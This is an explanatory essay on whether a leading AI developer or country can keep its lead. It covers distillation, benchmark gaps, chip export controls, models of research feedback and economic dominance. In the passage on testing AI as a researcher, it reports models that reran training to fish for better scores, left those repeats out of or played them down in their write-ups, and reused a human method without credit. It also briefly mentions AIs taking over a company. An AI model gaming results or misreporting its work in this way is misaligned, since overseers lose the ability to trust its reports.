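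Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the three. It takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. How well distillation works depends on the size of the student model and on what it has to learn. The original R1 scored 97 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 72 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 94 and 62 percent. One with 1.5 billion scored 84 percent on MATH but only 34 percent on GPQA, where guessing would give 25 percent. A small model can therefore learn a narrow skill without gaining most of the teacher's broader ability.

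Distillation might reduce the computation needed for a wide range of abilities several-fold, though Epoch AI regards the evidence for this as patchy. One of the better examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its training method. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model probably also has to learn by trial and error, and the follower needs its own computing power and training environments for that.

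Epoch AI concludes that a tenfold disadvantage shrinks but doesn't disappear, though a big breakthrough in algorithms could change this. At the growth rates in the "meek models" argument, the leader's effective computation multiplies by about 14 a year, so a tenfold deficit puts the follower roughly ten months behind. If distillation made the follower four times as efficient and did nothing for the leader, the gap would shrink to 2.5-fold, or about four months.

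### How far apart the developers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of dozens of tests into one score. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be converted into months of progress.

| Leader and follower | When | Gap in points | Gap in time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Google and Anthropic | May 2026 | About 3 | 2 to 3 months at the trend rate | Epoch AI |
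| Anthropic over OpenAI | November 2026 | 5, then about 0 | Eight days at most | Epoch AI |
| US over Chinese models | Since 2023 | Varies | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Fable 5 over Kimi K3 | Summer 2026 | 5 | About 4 months at the trend rate | SCSP |
| Closed over open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 8 on average | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |

The leading US laboratories are very close together. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about four months of progress at the trend rate. But on 17 November, eight days after the release of Fable 5.2, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI presumably had its next model almost ready, so the gap between released models had greatly exaggerated Anthropic's lead.

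Converting points to months also makes open-weight models look further behind. An eight-point gap equals nearly seven months of progress at the trend rate, but the lag measured by release dates averages only four months. Scores jump when laboratories release models, so the two methods can produce quite different estimates. The lag measured by release dates has changed little since an earlier Epoch AI estimate of three months.

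The gap between Chinese and US models is the most disputed. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat several US models on popular tests, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the size of the gap depended on the index. Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, which mostly weights agent tasks and short coding problems, and four to five months behind on the Epoch index.

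Those figures measure how much earlier a US model first reached Kimi K3's level. The clock-time lead measures how long a Chinese model will take to reach the US level, which scaling01 put at almost nine months, counting from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. This lead can be longer than those earlier figures if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did.

Government sources disagree too. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A US government centre found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like an American model released eight months earlier and that the gap was widening, although The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that independent measurements showed it roughly constant. Percentages are a poor measure of a lead because they have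 an upper limit. Fable 5.2 scores 174, 16 points above the 158 that SCSP gives for Kimi K3, but that compares a November model with a July one.

None of these figures measures how fast the follower would move without a leader to copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into a home-grown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the use of US models in research. If US companies slowed down, progress from distillation should slow too, so a follower four months behind might take much longer than four months to catch up.

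### Secrecy and withheld models

Secrecy alone seems to delay followers by months rather than years. The manufacturers in Mansfield's survey had strong reasons to keep their work secret, but rivals still learned how a new product worked within about a year. Reasoning models spread even faster. Know-how protects a lead for longer because followers need practice to develop a skill, which takes more time than learning a secret.

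A developer can also refuse to sell its best model. This prevents distillation, since nobody outside can collect the model's answers, but the developer gives up revenue. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. Its own employees had been using a version since 24 February, scaling01 notes, but the public got no model of similar ability until Fable 5 on 9 June. A rival hoping to distil a model of that level from a public service therefore had to start at least three and a half months after Anthropic's staff began using one. In November, Anthropic again restricted access, releasing Fable 5.2 to all paying customers but keeping its Mythos twin, which lacks the same safeguards, for vetted groups, Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*.

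When leading developers withhold their strongest models, the public gap between them and their followers is smaller than the real one. This may partly explain Kimi K3's apparent success in July, when scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models. Withholding also drives customers to substitutes. When the AI platform Hugging Face was responding to a break-in in the summer of 2026, commercial models refused to help because of their safety rules. The company used Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.2 instead, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*.

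### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that these controls could secure a durable lead. Laboratories need chips to train models, serve customers and run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a shortage slows all three. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as the US company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. In Anthropic's view, Chinese laboratories have stayed close because they smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distil US models. If governments closed these routes, the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

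Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with the companies that the controls restrict. But those companies agree that chips are the problem. Rhodium Group notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gap with the United States was mainly in computing resources.

US export controls on AI chips leak. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese trade figures show $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, but Malaysia's own figures show only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. The prices matched those of AI servers, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the pattern as consistent with smuggling, though not proof of it. Renting chips abroad is even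 easier. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because US law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it as of May.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, doubts that the United States can lock in its advantage. US companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, yet the gap between their models narrowed. This counts against the view that computing power decides everything. Anthropic can answer that smuggling and distillation made up the difference, and Rhodium Group agrees that tighter rules would test how much they contributed.

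The other objection is that export controls encourage China to make its own chips, as Britain's ban encouraged foreigners to build their own spinning machines. Since mid-2024, sales in China by the five largest foreign makers of chip-making equipment have shrunk by about 3 percent a year, while sales by the top five Chinese makers have grown by 36 percent. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls and is still far behind. Rhodium Group estimates that foreign firms still supply about three quarters of the equipment, and Chinese factories depend on them for maintenance. China also has responses that don't require better chips. It promotes cheap open-weight models, which accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, and it could withhold the magnets and raw materials that US manufacturers need.

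A chip factory is much harder to copy than a spinning frame. Slater could memorize the essentials of the frame, but no single engineer knows how to make an advanced chip and all the machines that produce it, so Chinese substitutes will probably take years. Epoch AI expects export controls to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, but is far less certain after that. Much of the disagreement over the controls is about when the prize will be won. Leaky controls that hold until 2030 may be enough if one country can win it by 2028, but if that takes until 2040, the same controls may have helped create a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers.

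## Whether a head start grows when research speeds itself up

If AI research speeds up enough, three months could bring as much progress as a decade once did, so even a three-month lead might leave one developer with far more powerful technology than anyone else. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in 2019 and withdrew it in January 2021 because of a mistake that is easy to repeat.

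### Thirty years at industrial speed

In his original essay, published by AI Impacts, Kokotajlo granted that AI may transform the world the way Paul Christiano had described, gradually and in many places at once, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He starts from the claim that a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to conquer the world at several moments in the last 300 years. He uses chess ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time, and guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had roughly that edge over the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In a fight between aeroplanes built 30 years apart, only ammunition would limit how many of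 the older planes the newer ones could shoot down.

If progress runs 10 times faster, a 3-year lead covers the same ground as a 30-year lead at the normal pace. At 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years does. Kokotajlo thinks technology projects often have leads of that size. He also thinks a project could extend its lead by hoarding its innovations while using everyone else's. The project with the largest hoard has the most innovations to work with, so it innovates fastest and its hoard grows fastest.

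Leaks or a lack of money could spoil this plan. Kokotajlo argues that spies and disloyal employees are still human, so secrets will not leak 10 to 100 times faster just because research speeds up that much. Investors or a rich parent company can also support a project for years without profits, as Google's parent company did for DeepMind. Britain failed to hoard its industrial technology, but it had to keep a whole economy's secrets for decades, whereas an AI company would have to keep only its own for a few years. Followers might form a coalition and shut the leader out of their own research. Kokotajlo expects such coalitions to be hard to organise, and points out that a successful one would amount to another single project with a decisive lead.

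In his illustration, leaks cut the leader's one-year head start to six months, by which time six months equals 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, so at the slower speeds this lead falls well short of the 30 years he started with. The comparison with 1939 also overstates the leader's advantage, because it gives Germany its factories and trained pilots along with its technology, and a laboratory that is 30 years ahead on paper has neither.

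### Two cars and a strong wind

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo retracted a different step. He had mistakenly treated a lead in secret ideas, which is a kind of capability lead, as if it were a lead in clock time. He still believed that a 30-year lead would once have been decisive and that short leads are common.

Suppose that a technology's capability grows at a constant rate g, so that it multiplies by e^(gt) in t years, and that the follower is d years behind. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then

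e^(gt) / e^(g(t − d)) = e^(gd).

If the growth rate g is 3 percent a year, a stand-in for the industrial era, a 30-year lead makes the leader's technology about 2.5 times as capable as the follower's, while a three-year lead makes it only 1.09 times as capable. If g rises to 30 percent, a three-year lead also makes it about 2.5 times as capable. The 2019 argument therefore works if the lead d stays at three years while g rises tenfold.

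A head start stays the same length in time if each project depends entirely on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares such projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they pick up speed, but the second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first.

Kokotajlo thought it more realistic that a leading project would make 10 percent of its new ideas itself and get the other 90 percent from public research. Most of the acceleration then comes from public research, which helps the leader and the follower equally. Suppose that the public produces 900 ideas a year, the leader adds 100 secret ones, and the follower adds 90 of its own. The follower gains 990 ideas a year, so if the leader is 1,000 ideas ahead, the follower is about a year behind. If all three rates rise tenfold, the follower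 gains 9,900 ideas a year, and the same 1,000 ideas are worth only about five weeks. After three years at the new speed, the leader is 1,300 ideas ahead, which is worth about seven weeks.

In the formula, d has fallen almost as fast as g has risen, so gd and the capability ratio have hardly changed. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a speed-up would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

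Public research speeds up all developers, and so do better chips for those who can buy them. A follower that copies a secret method within a few months also gets much of the benefit it would have gotten from publication. On the other hand, the leading AI laboratories now keep much of their work secret, so 90 percent may be too high for the public share. The truth is between the two cases. The delay shrinks as progress speeds up, but less than proportionally.

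### Which lead decides a conflict

The outcome of a battle depends on what each side's forces can do at the time, which suggests that the lead in capability decides it. When a reader made this argument to Kokotajlo, he answered "maybe" and proposed a way to check. If capability is what counts, the lead in years that a country needs to dominate the world should have shrunk in step with the rise in new ideas per year.

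The clock-time lead still matters because it determines how long the leader has to act. Suppose capability doubles every month and the leader is two months ahead, so its AI is four times as capable. If that AI designs a new weapon that takes a year to manufacture, the follower can have an equally good design two months later and start building too. Something similar happened after Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. The ship made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, but Germany had a comparable one in service about three years later, before Britain had built enough of them to gain a decisive advantage. Software can be copied without a factory, so a two-month lead might be plenty for a cyberattack.

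### When better AI does the research

So far g has been constant, or has jumped once for outside reasons. With research feedback, g depends on how good the technology already is. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) reduces the question to one number, r. Each time the total research effort put into AI software so far doubles, the software doubles r times. One doubling of the software means that the same chips can do twice as much AI work.

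Let E be the total effort so far and S the level of the software, so that S = E^r in suitable units. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the effort it adds each year is proportional to S. Therefore

dE/dt = S = E^r,

and S grows at the rate r × S^(1 − 1/r). If r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if r is less than 1, it slows down. Each improvement takes more work than the last because researchers find the easy ideas first, but each improvement also enlarges the workforce. Progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the work.

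Suppose two developers follow the same path, three months apart, and neither learns from the other. At the start, the leader's software is improving at a rate that would make it 2.7 times as capable in a year. The table shows the ratio of the leader's software capability to the follower's.

| Time from the start | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| 12 months | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
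| 21 months | 1.10 | 1.28 | 4 |
| 23 months | 1.09 | 1.28 | 16 |

The follower is three months behind in every cell. When r = 2, the equation gives infinite capability after 24 months, so some physical limit must stop the growth before then, and the follower would presumably reach the same limit three months after the leader. Until the follower reaches it, the gap in capability, which hardly mattered at first, is enormous. When r = 0.5, the same three-month lead matters less and less over time.

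A follower with half as many chips as the leader would take twice as long on each step, so its delay in clock time would also grow.

Eth and Davidson inferred from past improvements in algorithms that r could well be above 1, but the data are limited. Their calculation also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. If experiments matter as much as labour and the number of chips is fixed, quadrupling the workforce only doubles the pace of research, and r must exceed 2 before progress accelerates. But better software may let experiments run on fewer chips, which would lower that threshold.

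### Testing AI as a researcher

In the equation, AI does all the research, but recent tests suggest that the models of mid-2026 could not. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training technique. The researchers chose a technique that humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and made sure that neither model had seen the paper. Each model got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

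OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and accounting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced nothing useful. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

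GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which were newer, had apparently memorised the paper, but neither matched the original result. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. These models therefore have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a less well-defined job, investigating the central questions of two unpublished papers. Agents based on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 worked on each for up to six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and more for chips. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents'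 papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with ideas close to those of the human authors. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, took the weak results as refutations, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Both agents used less than half of their model budget. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults. Two papers are a small sample, and those who judged the papers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues found the papers so poor that a modest bias would hardly have changed the verdict.

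### Faster research with people still in charge

AI can greatly speed up research without being able to do all of it. In 2026 OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from what The Decoder calls a fairly underspecified prompt. Anthropic said in June that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, but that this ability "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It also said people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

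Companies have reasons to exaggerate how much AI speeds up their research, and sometimes to understate it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher.

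The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and including other companies' models lowered the main estimate to 1.4 times.

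Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is the hoarding Kokotajlo had in mind. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, but that the internal models make a lasting acceleration much harder to dismiss.

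If the pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must be multiplying the work of researchers by much more than two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) infers the size of this multiplier from the doubling. Overall progress depends on chips as well as software, so doubling its pace through software alone requires software to improve two to three times as fast. Software research needs both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. The faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

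For the same reason, the doubling is limited evidence about r. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. A doubled pace is good evidence of feedback, but it doesn't show whether the next doubling will come sooner than the last. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra's simple extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year.

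Faster research has a substantial effect on a race even if rivals speed up equally. At the earlier trend, the effective computation behind the best models grew about 14-fold a year, so a developer with a three-month lead had 1.9 times as much as its rival. If progress were twice as fast, the same lead would give it 3.7 times as much.

There is little sign yet that the time between the leader and its rivals is growing. In Epoch AI's list of record scores, Google took first place in November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI 23 days later. OpenAI then kept setting records for six months, until Anthropic overtook it in June 2026 by less than a point. Apart from GPT-4, no model has stayed on top for much more than three months, according to Stewart. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google was closer to the front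 than it had been since February. These companies were presumably all using AI in their research, which would explain why none pulled away. This is also an early test, since METR thinks other causes contributed more than AI to the acceleration of late 2025.

### Using the leader's model to overtake it

Research feedback helps the leader only if its models mainly speed up its own research. The economist Parker Whitfill has questioned whether they would. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then sells access to GPT-8. A rival could use GPT-8 to build GPT-9. The rival would then be ahead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

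The rival needs only a good research assistant for this, whereas distillation requires training on the leader's answers. A seller can't easily tell whether a customer who asks for help with a training program is a competitor or a university, so a ban in the terms of service would be hard to enforce.

The leader can, however, keep its best model for its own researchers and sell a weaker one. It can also limit how much work outsiders can buy, which matters if automated research takes huge numbers of queries. Anthropic already does the first, as its August 2026 risk report describes an internal-only model that is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, notes that the model was just 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index, or about a month's progress, but did much better on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers.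 A general index may therefore understate the lead that matters most for research feedback.

Whitfill's objection implies a limit on the leader's advantage even when the leader withholds its newest models. If the leader sells each model six months after its own staff start using it, the AI models a follower can use for research are never more than six months out of date. The follower still has to supply chips, data and people, so it may be further behind than that overall. The leader gives up more revenue the longer it waits to sell, and theft of the model would end the delay at once.

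### Firms and nations

Christiano objected to the 2019 essay largely because he doubted that a company could pull ahead technologically by hoarding its technology. He agreed that a major world power could do so and eventually "win a war handily", and that faster progress would shorten the time this takes. But he argued that if AI is making the whole economy grow very fast, a company that keeps its technology to itself gives up income while its rivals sell theirs and buy more chips. After a few years, even a rich parent company might be poor by comparison. A company that owned more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending.

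A government can avoid this trap by taxing the companies that sell AI and spending the money on a secret project, whose budget then grows with the economy. A company can avoid part of the problem by selling AI services without revealing how they work, though this exposes its models to distillation and to the kind of customer Whitfill describes.

Kokotajlo answers that a company need not fight its government if it can gain control of it through lobbying and activism, aided by advanced technology. He thinks small groups commonly take over large ones. He usually imagines that AIs have already taken over the company. He also thinks that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage.

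How much a head start is worth depends heavily on the speed of the takeoff. If a company produces 30 percent of new ideas and keeps them secret, while everyone shares the other 70 percent, it acquires ideas 100/70 times as fast as its rivals. If they start level, it is about 15 months ahead after three years. At ten times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, 15 months equals 13 years of industrial-era progress, less than half of the 30 years that Kokotajlo thinks a conqueror would have needed. At a hundred times the speed, it equals about 130 years.

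## When an economic lead compounds

A country that grows faster than everyone else for long enough will eventually produce nearly all of the world's output, even without conquering its rivals. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably do this, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much, so his argument will mainly interest readers who do.

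### Growth that accelerates with size

If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grew at 3 percent a year, it would still be eight times the size a century from now. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output to build still more.

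In the simplest version of the argument, countries neither trade nor copy each other, and the output of each one follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that two blocs start with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4, and that k is 0.05. At first the larger bloc grows at 3 percent a year and the smaller at 2 percent. After 30 years their outputs are 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 and 0.4/(1 − 0.6) = 1, so the larger bloc's share has risen from 60 to 86 percent. Three years later it is 98 percent.

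The smaller bloc is following the same path about 17 years behind. As with AI software, the delay stays constant, but the gap widens because growth accelerates. In Davidson's example, a country's economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3 percent growth. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

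The equation also gives the larger bloc infinite output after 33 years, so it must stop holding before then. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), friction usually bends such growth into an S-shaped curve long before that point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models how a need for human labour, computing power or data could break the feedback, though a richer economy can relieve some of these shortages by spending more on computing and data collection. Davidson's argument holds only if output comes to double every couple of years before growth levels off. He thinks AI labour and physical infrastructure might both eventually double in weeks.

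### Trade and self-sufficiency

Because countries trade, the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with each other, it would fall behind. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

He thinks the United States could get there. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900, and if the American economy grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world, its share would be 72 percent. But Britain took four centuries, and eightfold relative growth is much easier from a share of 1 percent than from 25 percent. Alternatively, the United States could form a bloc with its allies. Davidson's rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia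 add up to 50.5 percent.

A majority this narrow would give little advantage for a long time. Under the equation above, a bloc with 49.5 percent of world output is less than ten months behind one with 50.5 percent on the same growth path. The larger bloc would reach 90 percent only after growing about 400-fold, by which time it would be doubling in under a month. With a 60–40 split, it would have to grow only 16-fold.

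No country can make everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off from trade, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chip-making machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and could use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms of trade. It could also separate gradually, which he considers more likely.

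Whether a leader can bear the loss from separation depends on how fast the economy is already growing. In the equation, a bloc that falls from 0.6 to 0.2 takes 67 years to recover, while one that falls from 60 to 20 takes eight months. Davidson is therefore right that a leader might accept this loss during very fast growth, but it would be a terrible choice at today's growth rates. ASML would also have some bargaining power, since it could wait a few months for the follower's AI to improve and work with the follower instead.

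### Whether followers can copy fast enough

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. American companies would not try to prevent such adoption. An American company's AI system in the United States could teach workers at a German company to convert their factory to make robots, and both companies would profit. But Germany would then have the factory and some of the know-how. Since most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, he expects most of the new manufacturing to be there too. He later argued in *Tom Davidson's Shortform* that much of the money would therefore go to other countries, provided they kept access to the best AI.

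To outgrow the world, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales, which would make its country poorer in the short run in exchange for a larger share later. Davidson can imagine a small group doing this after a coup, or the United States and its allies doing it to authoritarian countries by extending their export controls on chips.

In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that no such effort would be needed. He expected copying, like leaks, to stay at human speed, so a foreign product would be obsolete before engineers had taken it apart and learned to make it. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would replace the people who know the secrets. Davidson asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, given that a copier starts with more clues.

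Davidson assumed that German companies trying to catch up could use American AI, or Chinese AI that was six months behind, whereas Kokotajlo was imagining people working without AI. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months out of date would copy faster than people can, but still far too slowly. Davidson agreed that this was plausible, estimating that in a very fast takeoff, six months might be worth a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. But he argued that software must stop improving at some point, and that Germany would soon afterwards have AI that was about as good. If the robots and factories would still take years to build, Germany could catch up.

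Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long it takes to transform physical industry. Kokotajlo expects this to happen so quickly that the leader would already have more than half of the economy that matters for future growth. He thinks even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Nobody has seen an economy of robots that build robots, so there is little evidence about how quickly one would double in size.

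Followers can also fall behind when no one keeps the technology secret. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) models poor countries that automate their economies in the same way as rich ones, but ten years later. One reason for the delay is low wages. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not if it replaces a worker in Malawi who costs $2,000. In the central scenario, growth approaches 18 percent a year under full automation, and after 25 years average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

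That estimate is for poor countries, and China would presumably adopt the technology much sooner. If rapid growth then continues everywhere at the same rate, the gap stays at its new size. If the boost is temporary, it ends in the leading countries first and the others catch up.

### Coalitions and companies

A coalition that outgrew everyone else would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If a hundred people had equal shares of the world economy, 51 of them could trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the first coalition. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a coalition together, that AI might help its members make binding promises, and that a single country's government can stop parts of the country from breaking away. That last point doesn't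 help an alliance, and on his figures only an alliance has a majority today, which it would lose if Australia left.

A company would be easier to coordinate than a country, but it would start with far less. Davidson supposes that one company has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and owns $1 trillion worth of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, the company would have to double its machines and factories every month, which would bring them to $512 trillion. Davidson originally expected doubling to take about a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion worth after nine months. He later decided that the nine months should start after AI software's most rapid improvement, which makes the scenario more plausible. He still considers it unlikely, partly because a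 government would have strong reasons to intervene.

### Resources that nobody owns yet

Once the leader reaches the limits of technology, its growth slows and the followers catch up. In Davidson's second route to dominance, the leader would prevent this by taking control of the Sun's energy while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could keep its advantage after everyone had the same technology. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system, its temporary lead would become permanent. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of output could claim much more than 60 percent of the solar system.

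Whether an economic lead compounds probably depends on whether one side starts first. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes machines that mine asteroids and build solar collectors around the Sun, then use the energy to build more. It estimates that the first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years. A rival that started then would have to invest $40 billion to match an original investment of $500 million. If the late rival instead made the same investment as the first mover, and both grew at the same rate until they ran out of material, the first mover would end up with almost 99 percent of the collectors. It could also build closer to the Sun and shade its rival's collectors. But if two countries started together with 60 and 40 percent of the machines, they would finish with the same shares of the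 collectors.

One commenter doubted that any country with this technology would give a rival even a year's head start. Another pointed out that most of the technology doesn't exist, and that a crash programme to develop it would be hard to hide. Davidson replied that growth on Earth has so far to go that one country might become dominant before space matters.

### RAND's model of three gaps

In Davidson's equation, an economy grows faster because it is larger. Sytsma, in the RAND report that introduced the term decisive economic advantage, instead models how the gaps between a leader and a follower change. The technology gap, x, compares the quality of their technology. The deployment gap, z, compares how much AI labour their economies use, and the hardware gap, h, compares their chips, data centres and power supplies. Each gap is a difference between logarithms. A gap of 0 means that the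 two are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. With simplified letters, the equations are

dx/dt = φ + ax + β min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + bz + ρx − τ max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + ch + μy,

where y is the income gap.

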